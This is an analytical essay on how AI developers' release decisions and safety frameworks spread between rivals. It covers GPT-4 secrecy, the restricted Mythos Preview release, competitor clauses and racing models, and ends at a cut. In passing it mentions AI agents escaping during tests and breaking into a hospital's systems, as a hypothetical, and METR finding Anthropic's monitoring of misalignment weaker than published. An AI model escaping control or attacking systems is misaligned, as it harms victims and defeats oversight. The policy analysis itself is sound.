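When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its technical report omitted the model's size and design, as well as the computing power, data and method used to train it. The report cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Three years earlier, OpenAI had published GPT-3's size and a list of its training data sources. It had also disclosed GPT-2's size, even when it withheld the model itself.

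Google made a similar change two months later, withholding the size of its PaLM 2 model although it had published the size of the original PaLM in 2022. The practice has continued. When Anthropic released two new models in June 2026, the article *Behold Mythos!*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, listed their size, design, training data and methods as undisclosed.

To measure such changes, researchers at Stanford and other universities publish the Foundation Model Transparency Index. It scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose about how they build their models, how the models work and how people use them.

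| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | 40 or 41 | 95 |

Even the best scores in the 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index were disappointing (Stanford HAI, *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*). The average score in the latest edition, from 2025, was 40 according to Stanford University (2025) and 41 according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

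The scores are weak evidence that GPT-4 led to the fall after 2024. The researchers changed the questions in 2025 and made several of them harder. They also scored four companies for the first time, including DeepSeek and xAI, so the averages before and after the change cover different sets of companies and questions. The index began seven months after the GPT-4 report, so there is no earlier score to compare with. The average also rose by 21 points in 2024, when OpenAI's example was still recent. The eight companies in both of the first two editions gained 19 points on average, though OpenAI itself gained only one.

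The subjects companies disclose least about are more informative than the averages. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that these were training data, training compute and what happens once people use the models. The GPT-4 report had left out the first two. But companies had reasons to keep quiet besides following that example. Copyright owners began suing over training data in 2023, and the details became more valuable as the market grew.

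OpenAI's example may have made it more respectable for companies to withhold information, but it didn't force them to, and not all of them did. In 2025 IBM scored 95 for transparency, while the lowest scores were 14. Stanford University concludes that transparency depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritize it, rather than on incentives across the industry.

The effect on care is mixed. Withholding a training method can slow down people who would copy a dangerous model, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to check a developer's statements and for followers to learn from its experience. OpenAI also encouraged a better practice when it released GPT-4 with a separate document on the model's dangers and the tests the company had run. Leading developers now routinely publish such "system cards" with new models.

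### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not make the model generally available. Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic wanted to give the software industry time to prepare before such abilities became common (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*).

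Anthropic gave the model to organizations that could use it for defense instead of releasing it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to groups that secure open-source software.

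OpenAI announced something similar a week later in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). The company introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of an existing model that refuses fewer security tasks, and at first limited it to vetted security companies, organizations and researchers.

OpenAI and Anthropic probably reached the idea of a limited release separately. OpenAI had started its program for vetted users in February. On the day of Anthropic's announcement, Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was already finalizing a model like Mythos for release to a small set of companies. Both companies had been measuring their models' hacking skills and could see them improving. Anthropic's announcement may still have affected when and how OpenAI presented its own release.

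OpenAI also disagreed with Anthropic about how widely to grant access. It planned to admit thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams, and wrote that companies should not "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". In late April it released its next model, GPT-5.5, to the public with guardrails. In May it offered approved defenders a version with fewer restrictions, which OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes as a limited preview.

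GPT-5.5 was nearly as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic was holding back. The UK's AI Security Institute gave both models a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in two, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). No model before Mythos had completed it. Ten attempts are too few to say which model is better, but they are enough to show that Anthropic's lead was small. Within about three weeks of Anthropic's decision, the public could use a comparable model from a rival, with only the guardrails to stop misuse.

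Google's response came later and fits imitation better. Google was a launch partner in Glasswing, so it had seen Anthropic's arrangement from the inside. In July Google DeepMind (2026) announced that only governments and trusted partners would get Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a model for finding and fixing software flaws. It said this would give defenders "a head start", the phrase Anthropic had used in April. But Google faced the same danger as the others, and by then it had two examples to copy. TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026) noted that Google had published neither its criteria for choosing partners nor a date for general release. Google later set up a broader scheme for vetted customers, agencies and security companies, described in its *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*.

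A developer that publishes its model's weights can't adopt this kind of limit because it can't vet the people who download them. It can only delay publication or try to train the model without the dangerous skills. It is unclear whether any open-weight developer did either because of Mythos. After the July attack, Hugging Face found that at least one, Z.ai, still offered help that the restricted services refused.

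Anthropic soon moved toward OpenAI's approach. On June 9, two months after the original announcement, it released a model of the same class, Fable 5, to everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that an older model answers instead when users ask about cybersecurity or biology. Selected partners got the same model with fewer safeguards, under the name Mythos 5. OpenAI had been offering a guarded version to the public and a less restricted one to vetted defenders since early May. So Anthropic, though the first mover, may have learned from OpenAI, unless it had planned this approach from the start.

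Glasswing raised the level of care for people who depend on software. Defenders had several weeks to repair flaws before the public could use a comparable model, and later cybersecurity models came with some vetting of users. But it disadvantaged those not on the list, such as small companies that also had systems to defend.

### How a release becomes a precedent

Early release decisions influence rivals most directly through imitation, which is easier when the first mover publishes its methods. In August 2019, OpenAI released a template of the legal agreement it had used to share GPT-2 with outside researchers, so that other laboratories would not have to draft their own. Once enough companies copy a safeguard, it can become an industry custom that courts take into account.

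Users' expectations can push companies to follow a rival even when they don't want to imitate anyone. After millions of people had used ChatGPT for free, a company without a capable chatbot looked as if it had fallen behind. Glasswing may have created a different expectation, that companies responsible for important software will get early access to models that can attack it.

Expectations of release and of restraint both put pressure on rivals, but the pressure to release is stronger. A company gains an advantage by launching early or disclosing less even if nobody copies it, but it loses sales by holding back unless its rivals hold back too, so a single rival's release can end a precedent of restraint. That helps explain why restraint has been short-lived. OpenAI acknowledged that other groups had already released larger models by the time it published the full GPT-2, and it was finishing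 the staged release partly to provide a complete test case.

People also carry practices with them when they change jobs. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark co-wrote the GPT-2 announcement, then left OpenAI and helped found Anthropic. Anthropic later held back Claude in 2022 and Mythos Preview in 2026. The three may have brought staged release with them, or they may have been cautious people who would have made the same choices if GPT-2 had never existed. Clark's later doubts about GPT-2 show that someone can also leave with the opposite lesson.

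Finally, each release changes the baseline for judging later ones. It lowers the marginal risk of similar releases that follow, and developers consider marginal risk when deciding what is safe to publish. GPT-2 is an unusually clear example because researchers at Cornell University measured how credible people found text from three versions of the model. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million one scored 6.72, and the full model scored 6.91. OpenAI cited the small gain from 6.72 to 6.91 as a reason to release the full model.

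That was reasonable once the 774-million version was public. But the gain over the 355-million version was 0.84, more than four times as large. A company that compares each model only with the previous one can approve a series of small steps that it would have refused to take all at once. The same can happen between companies, with each follower pointing to the model released just before its own. The first mover can't prevent all of this, but it sets the first baseline, and nobody can lower that baseline once it has published the model's weights.

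## How published safety policies spread and changed

A safety framework is a developer's published policy stating which capabilities trigger which safeguards. Companies publish these frameworks with dates and lists of changes, so one company's influence on another is easier to trace in them than in release decisions, where it is often hard to detect. METR, one of the two groups that later investigated the attack on Hugging Face, proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic became the first company to adopt it that September. By January 2026, California required a framework from every large frontier developer.

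### Anthropic's if-then promise

Anthropic's original policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company would pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready. According to the original wording, which PC Gamer quotes, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" when safety procedures fall behind.

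One threshold in a later version of Anthropic's policy was the ability to significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a biological weapon. If tests showed that a model could do this, Anthropic had to protect the model's weights against theft and block misuse before releasing it.

A rule like this ties the duty to the capability, so a company that crosses the threshold first owes the same safeguards as one that crosses it two years later. But the first company's job is harder because it has to work out which safeguards are good enough.

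### From one company to twelve

OpenAI followed on December 18, 2023, with a framework that rated models from low to critical risk and limited what it would release or develop at each rating. Google DeepMind published its own framework on May 17, 2024. The timing is consistent with imitation, but both companies may also have been responding to METR, which was recommending such policies to all developers, or to the British government, which had asked leading companies for them in 2023.

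Later versions of the policies contain better evidence of copying. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI acknowledged that its new reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework had helped it decide which dangers to track. Meta had published that framework only two months earlier, so a company that adopted a policy late influenced one of the first to adopt one.

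Governments were responsible for much of the spread of safety policies. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below them. They were to publish their frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published frameworks or drafts in the first ten days of that month. Google DeepMind (2025) updated its framework in the same period and called the Seoul commitments an important step toward common standards. The deadline explains this cluster of publications better than admiration for Anthropic does, though the companies followed a format that Anthropic had been the first to use.

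Four more companies signed later, bringing the total to twenty. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published policies in December 2025, ten months after the deadline. Mistral, IBM and Samsung had signed at Seoul but were not on the list. The list also omitted Z.ai, the Chinese developer whose model Hugging Face later used to analyze the attack.

METR also recorded which elements each policy contained:

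| Element | Policies that include it (of 12) |
|---|---|
| Safeguards for deployed models | 12 |
| Some form of internal or external oversight | 12 |
| A procedure for updating the policy | 12 |
| Protection of model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| A schedule for testing | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

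Every company promised safeguards and oversight of some kind. A third did not promise to stop development under any stated conditions, although that promise was central to Anthropic's original policy.

The counts also make the policies look more alike than they are. Cohere's framework concentrates on harms such as malware and discriminatory outputs and gives less attention to catastrophes. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk in 2025, and critics objected (Fortune, 2025). Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework, by contrast, covers "harmful manipulation". Meta's thresholds depend on whether its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. A follower that used the same wording could argue that its model never reaches the threshold because a rival's model already enables the same catastrophe.

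### From company policy to law

GovAI describes the frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, and the rules closely resemble the frameworks. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a company must define risk levels by what its model can do, including at least one level the model has not yet reached. SB 53 requires large developers to describe the thresholds they use and how they assess them.

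The EU's Code and California's SB 53 treat the promise to pause differently. Companies that sign the Code agree to go ahead with a model only if they find its risks acceptable. SB 53 has no such rule, so under that law a promise to pause is binding only if a company puts it in its own framework.

This gives companies a reason to be careful about what they write down. Anthropic and OpenAI now keep separate documents for their legal obligations. OpenAI (2026) said in May that its new Frontier Governance Framework applies the relevant parts of its older framework to California and EU requirements. The older framework also covers internal practices that go beyond the law. Separating the documents makes it easier for regulators to see what a company accepts as binding, but may leave its more ambitious promises outside what California can enforce.

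### Whether companies kept their promises

In July 2023, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including on outside testing and the security of model weights. Nine more companies joined later. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all sixteen on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. For protecting model weights, the average was only 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. A company that scored zero may have had good security and good reasons to keep the details private, but outsiders had no way to tell.

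The Future of Life Institute publishes an AI Safety Index, in which a panel of experts grades companies. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI had the highest overall grade, a C+. None of the eight companies got better than a D for preparing to control AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The institute campaigns for stricter rules, and the grades partly reflect how much the panel thinks companies should do.

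Better evidence comes from what companies did when a model approached one of their own thresholds. Anthropic first applied its stricter safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Eight days earlier, it had narrowed its security standard, which no longer required protecting the weights against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic said the main danger came from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal a model made little difference. That may be right, but it is hard to hold a company to a standard that it changes just before having to meet it.

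In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was preparing a model called Astra. Its safety framework required it to halt development of any model at the "Critical" level until it had specified adequate safeguards. It had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On August 7, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was still rewriting the framework eleven days later.

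OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks because of the Hugging Face attack and the early results from Astra, and it held back its largest planned training run for longer. Smaller-scale training continued under stricter controls, and the large run restarted on August 28. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as what it monitors. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient. The company released it two days later. At the end of that month, OpenAI was still working on a framework for safety documentation during training.

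So the threshold had an expensive effect, but OpenAI wrote much of the standard while trying to meet it, which is a predictable difficulty for a first mover. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had identified a related weakness in 2025, that the framework didn't state how confident OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked.

METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic's risk reports go deeper than any scorecard because METR saw material the public did not. In October it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models had been low that July, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In November METR added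 that Anthropic's August report had understated how much the company's research was accelerating. A follower that relied on the published reports would have learned too little and might have copied monitoring that worked less well than it appeared to.

### Promises that depend on rivals

A competitor clause lets a developer relax a safeguard because rivals do not apply it. OpenAI added one to its safety framework in April 2025. If another company releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm the rival's release and conclude that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. When OpenAI released Astra, it relied on the framework's ordinary test,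 not this clause.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is worded more loosely than OpenAI's policy. It warns that some safeguards will protect society only if all relevant organizations provide similar protection. When the company decides whether the risk of misuse is acceptable, it may consider what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. It may also treat its security against theft as adequate if it matches that of similar models, whereas OpenAI has to stay ahead of the rival it cites. The passage doesn't require Google DeepMind to announce when it relies on such a match.

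On February 24, 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped its general promise to pause. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic won't commit to following the recommendations on its own. It reasons that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen".

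The company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. Semafor quotes an executive who saw no sense in making "unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead". Yet Anthropic and others had promised at Seoul to stop if they couldn't keep risks below their thresholds, with no exception for competition.

Anthropic replaced the promise to pause with commitments that depend on where its rivals stand. Most of these commitments concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that can replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost or dramatically accelerate AI progress.

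| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
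| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at no greater cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| A competitor is close behind, and its safeguards are weak or unknown | No commitment to delay, though Anthropic would "strongly consider" a pause |

The first row sets a heightened duty for first movers, and the company that wrote it might be one. The duty applies only to a company with a clear lead and ends when followers catch up. In November 2026 Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, based mainly on what it expected from future models. The strictest commitment still may not apply, because OpenAI nearly matched Mythos Preview's hacking skills within weeks and Anthropic would struggle to find clear evidence that it has no close rival.

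The new policy does add some requirements. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months. If it justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that rivals pose similar risks, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company's mission, must both approve. It must also explain how its safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to seek regulation.

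Critics focused more on what Anthropic had given up. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many close observers thought the company had broken its commitments, and asked, "If Anthropic can’t make the commitment, why should anyone else?" Anthropic's promise had helped persuade other companies to make similar ones, so dropping it may weaken theirs too.

### How the first release can set the limit for everyone

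Companies that judge a release by its marginal risk may lower their safeguards to a rival's level. Suppose companies A, B and C each build a model that could help someone attack a power company. A releases first, with safeguards that stop a determined attacker 80% of the time. B could stop the attacker 99% of the time, but its policy lets it match the last release, so it settles for 80%, and C then does the same.

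A's choice has become the minimum for all three, even if A made it in a hurry. If A had started at 99%, neither B nor C could have cited a rival's weak safeguards as a reason to go lower. OpenAI's stricter wording would help only a little, because B would have to do better than A, but 81% would be enough. C could also compare itself with A and choose 81%.

Developers can defend this reasoning. If developer B stops 99% of attackers while developer A stops 80%, an attacker B refuses can go to A. B's extra safeguards then inconvenience its legitimate customers and may protect almost nobody. OpenAI has argued that advanced hacking abilities will not stay with a few American companies for long, because techniques spread and competitors adapt. The faster these abilities spread, the sooner a follower can use this defense.

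The weakness in the argument is that an attacker can try all three models. If the safeguards fail independently, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is

1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%.

The risk would be 20% with A's model alone, and about 22% (1 − 0.8 × 0.99²) if B and C had used their better safeguards. Matching A more than doubles the risk, although B can say that it added only 16 percentage points and C that it added about 13. Their defense is stronger if the same trick defeats all three models, because then the second and third attempts add nothing. Real safeguards probably fall between that case and fully independent failures.

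The defense also works only for misuse. If B's agents escape during a test and break into a hospital's computers, A's model would not have done so otherwise. Google DeepMind's framework partly reflects this difference. It lists rivals' models as a consideration for misuse but not for the dangers of automated AI research, though it lets the company match others' security in both cases. OpenAI's clause covers all the dangers the company tracks, including AI that improves itself.

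Companies can limit the damage by measuring danger against a fixed baseline. In its threshold for help with biological weapons, OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares its models with a world without generative AI. A rival's release can therefore change which safeguards the company considers sufficient, but it can't make a dangerous model count as safe. Anthropic similarly promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the company adds little to the total.

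### What happened in the chemical industry

In December 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Chemical companies feared for their reputations and faced possible new laws. The Canadian industry began a program called Responsible Care the next year, and the main American trade association adopted it a few years later. Members had to commit to a set of principles and to codes of practice on matters such as pollution, plant safety and emergency planning. In its early years the American program relied on companies to report their own progress and had no outside audits or effective penalties.

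King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the chemical industry's Responsible Care program worked, using federal data on toxic emissions from more than 3,000 facilities between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and allowed for differences in size and type of business. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to be members. After the program began, members improved more slowly than nonmembers. King and Lenox concluded that companies could benefit from the program's reputation without making the improvements it called for, and that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions.

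The study compared companies that were not randomly assigned to the program, so members might have done even worse without it. Nonmembers may have improved partly because Responsible Care raised expectations for everyone. Emissions also reveal little about how well companies prevent rare disasters like Bhopal, which is closer to the purpose of AI frameworks. But a later study by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), which compared similar plants, also found that members did worse, with their toxicity-weighted pollution rising by about 16% relative to that of nonmembers. The American association began requiring outside certification in the 2000s.

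California can now fine a large AI developer that violates its own framework, which is an advantage over the program King and Lenox studied, but the AI frameworks are harder to judge. King and Lenox could compare members with nonmembers because a 1986 law made large plants publish their toxic emissions whether or not they had joined. AI developers have no equivalent obligation to publish their accidents, and California keeps the incident reports it receives confidential. Nobody outside the industry can yet check whether the twelve companies with frameworks have had fewer accidents than the eight that signed at Seoul or later and were missing from METR's list.

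## Whether a leader can afford more care than its rivals

Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model while it has a clear lead, but makes no such promise when a competitor is close behind. The idea is that precautions take time, so a company with a clear lead can take more of them before anyone overtakes it. How many more depends on the length of the lead and on what rivals do when the leader slows down. Economists and philosophers have studied the effect of the lead's length with mathematical models of races. Researchers have also studied how rivals respond, using laboratory experiments in which one member of a group acts before the rest.

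### A race in which safety costs speed

In the best-known model, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which stands for its skill and resources. It chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is

*c* − *s*,

and the team with the highest score wins. A weaker team can therefore beat a stronger one by cutting more corners. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' precautions make no difference, because only the first AI counts.

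A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its "enmity" toward other teams. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't mind whose AI succeeds, while a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

### How much safety a lead allows

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without tempting the runner-up to overtake. The runner-up has two options:

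1. It can let the leader win. The leader's AI succeeds with probability *s*, and the runner-up then gets 1 − *e*, so its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*).
2. It can overtake. To make up the gap, it has to cut its own safety to just under *s* − Δ, and its expected payoff is about the same number.

The runner-up holds back as long as *s* − Δ is no more than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. So the leader chooses

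*s* = Δ/*e*,

or complete safety if Δ/*e* is more than 1.

With an enmity of 0.5 and a long lead of 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, and the chance of disaster is 20%. With a short lead of 0.05, it chooses 0.1, and the chance of disaster is 90%. If enmity fell to 0.05, even the short lead would allow complete safety. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing technology or merging projects.

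If a leader with the short lead has a duty to keep its safety at 0.8 anyway, then by the same arithmetic the runner-up overtakes it with a safety level just under 0.75. The leader loses the race, but the chance of disaster is only about 25%, far below the 90% it would otherwise have been. This result depends on there being only one serious rival. If a third team is 0.05 behind the second, those two race each other, the second cuts its safety to 0.1, and the risk returns to 90%, so the leader has given up the race without making anyone safer.

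### More rivals, and more knowledge of them

The table below shows the chance of disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas, when enmity is at its maximum and each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

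Extra teams usually add danger. When everyone's capability is known, they do so because the top two teams are likely to be closer together. Extra teams don't add danger when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than corner-cutting, because then only weak teams take risks, and with many teams the winner is rarely weak.

In the model, teams are safest when they know nothing about who is ahead. If enmity is low and capability matters little, though, knowing everyone's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own. The benefit of ignorance need not count against a first mover's duty to share what it learns, because the information in the model is about who is ahead. A company can explain how its agents escaped without revealing how good its next model is. Publishing benchmark scores is harder to defend on this view, since rivals can use them to judge how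 close they are.

Racing is bad for the teams too. When two teams are fully informed, each wins half the time and has an average payoff of 0.29. If both chose complete safety, each would still win half the time, but its average payoff would be 0.5.

### Disasters that everyone shares

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that a disaster in this model hurts every firm equally. Investors normally have good reason to wait when they might make a costly, irreversible mistake. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that shared harm removes this reason in a race to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual work). If a company expects its rival to go ahead and run the same risk, it faces the catastrophe whether or not it waits, so only the prize affects its decision.

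*To regulate or not* (2019) makes the opposite assumption, that the risk falls only on the unsafe developer. In its model, safe developers pay for precautions and move at normal speed, while unsafe ones skip them and move faster. If cutting corners raises a company's chance of finishing first from 50% to 80%, but brings a 40% chance of an accident that makes it lose the prize, its chance of finishing first and keeping the prize is 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%. That is lower than 50%, so the company does better by being careful, even with no lead.

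Real accidents fall between risks that everyone shares and risks that only the developer bears. Everyone would suffer from human extinction, whereas a break-in at another company mostly hurts that company and the reputation of the developer responsible. Liability shifts part of the cost to the developer, so it bears more of the risk itself. A legal duty of care can therefore change how much care a company can take without falling behind its rivals, at least for accidents whose damages it could pay.

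### What one company's restraint achieves

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses a newer model and reaches a different conclusion about acting alone. In the model, three equally matched companies divide their computing power among customers, safety research and research on stronger models. Every company's research adds to the danger, not only the winner's, and safety knowledge builds up over time. Arriving first helps but does not guarantee the prize. A one-year lead multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5, which gives it a 55% chance of the prize against two rivals that are level with each other.

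Gan's figures describe a scenario with a 75% chance of catastrophe if companies race through the last 18 months before AI surpasses the best human experts in every field. He takes that estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The table shows what happens in the scenario if one company, or all three, cut the share of computing used for research below its initial 50%.

| Restrained company's research share | Rivals' share if it acts alone | Risk if it acts alone | Risk if all three do the same |
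|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

Even the most extreme restraint by one company achieves only 27% of what a common rule would. By the paper's formulas, about 14 of the 18 percentage points that restraint removes come from the restrained company's own research, and the other 4 from its rivals slowing down.

A company that cuts its research share to 10% for that small benefit arrives about ten months after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize falls from 33% to about 19%. Its rivals arrive only about two weeks later than they would have, which is roughly 5% of the company's own delay. Gan also finds that rivals may speed up in response to a small act of restraint if the prize is small compared with what each company keeps regardless of who wins.

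The benefit of a common rule depends heavily on the assumed danger. The rule lowers the risk by 69 points if the risk from racing is 75%, but by only 21 points, to about 4%, if that risk is 25%. All three companies also start level, so the results don't show how much a company that is already ahead could do.

Gan concludes that if every company published its research findings immediately, the race would stop because none could get ahead. This is nearly the opposite of the earlier model's conclusion about openness. The two results are compatible because a company hurries when it learns that a rival is close, but has no reason to hurry if it also receives the rival's discoveries. In practice, though, companies publish late and keep some work private, and foreign competitors can read whatever they publish.

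### How long the leads are

On December 3, 2026, the best model with downloadable weights, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on the market. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated this from benchmark scores and put the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind.

Other estimates of the gap vary by skill and test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* project put the gap in hacking at six to seven months in October. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, had put it at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten on tests with private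 ones. One likely reason for the difference is that public questions sometimes end up in training data, so the private tests may measure the gap better.

A leader's nearest closed rival can be much closer behind than any model the public can download. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 trailed Anthropic's Mythos Preview by only about three weeks. A lead that short limits how long a company can delay its next model before it risks losing customers to the rival. A company that restricts who can use a dangerous skill is limited instead by the months until anyone can download a similar model without effective safeguards.

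Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that open models have caught up so much that restricting one leading model no longer matters much. That is a good argument against relying on restrictions permanently, but a delay of several months can still give software makers enough time to find and repair serious flaws. The repairs can also help attackers. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update. The AI Security Institute warns that a shrinking gap between open and leading models leaves defenders less time to prepare, according to The Decoder.

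To apply the first model to these leads, we need to know how much time a company could save by dropping all its precautions. Suppose it is six months. A three-month lead then counts as 0.5, which allows complete safety if enmity is also 0.5. At the same enmity, a three-week lead counts as about 0.12 and allows a safety level of only 0.23. If dropping all precautions saved two years, even the three-month lead would allow a safety level of just 0.25.

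A company three months ahead of its rivals could take a two-week pause, like the one OpenAI took in August, and still be ahead. But if it paused that long before every major step and its rivals never did, it would lose its lead after about six pauses.

### Leading by example in the laboratory

In the models, rivals care only about their own payoffs. But many people are conditional cooperators, who will do their share if others do. Economists study them with public-goods games. In a typical version, each of four players gets 25 tokens. A token is worth 1 to a player who keeps it. If she puts it in a common pot instead, every player, including her, gets 0.4. Each player ends up with 25 if everyone keeps everything and 40 if everyone gives everything. But each token a player gives leaves her 0.6 worse off, so a purely selfish player gives nothing.

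In *Leading by example with and without exclusion power in voluntary contribution experiments*, Güth, Levati and colleagues (2007) had one player contribute first, where the others could see. This raised contributions, especially when the leader could also exclude players. In *The dos and don'ts of leadership in sequential public goods experiments*, Rivas and Sutter (2008) compared results from two of these groups with four new versions of the game, using averages over the first 16 rounds.

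| Version | Share of tokens contributed |
|---|---|
| No leader | 40% |
| Leader contributes last | 44% |
| Experimenters decide who goes first | 35% |
| A player may volunteer to go first | 63% |
| Leader goes first and can reward one follower | 57% |
| Leader goes first and can exclude one follower | 83% |

Going first had no effect by itself when the experimenters assigned the role. Players who volunteered to go first had much more influence, which suggests that a first mover's care may influence rivals less if a law requires it. The comparison with law is loose, however, because the experimenters decided only who went first and left the players free to contribute nothing.

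Some leaders could bar one player from the next round. That player kept her 25 tokens but received nothing from the pot. Leaders mostly barred those who gave least. Contributions in these groups stayed high for all 16 rounds, but declined in groups with no leader or with rewards. Gürerk and colleagues (2018) similarly found that rewards and punishments worked better than leading by example, and that setting an example added nothing once a leader could reward or punish.

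An AI company has no equivalent power over its rivals. It can keep a careless developer out of a joint research program, but that developer still gets the main benefit of everyone else's caution, which is a lower risk of catastrophe. Governments have something closer to that power, since they can deny a company chips or customers.

### How far followers undercut the leader

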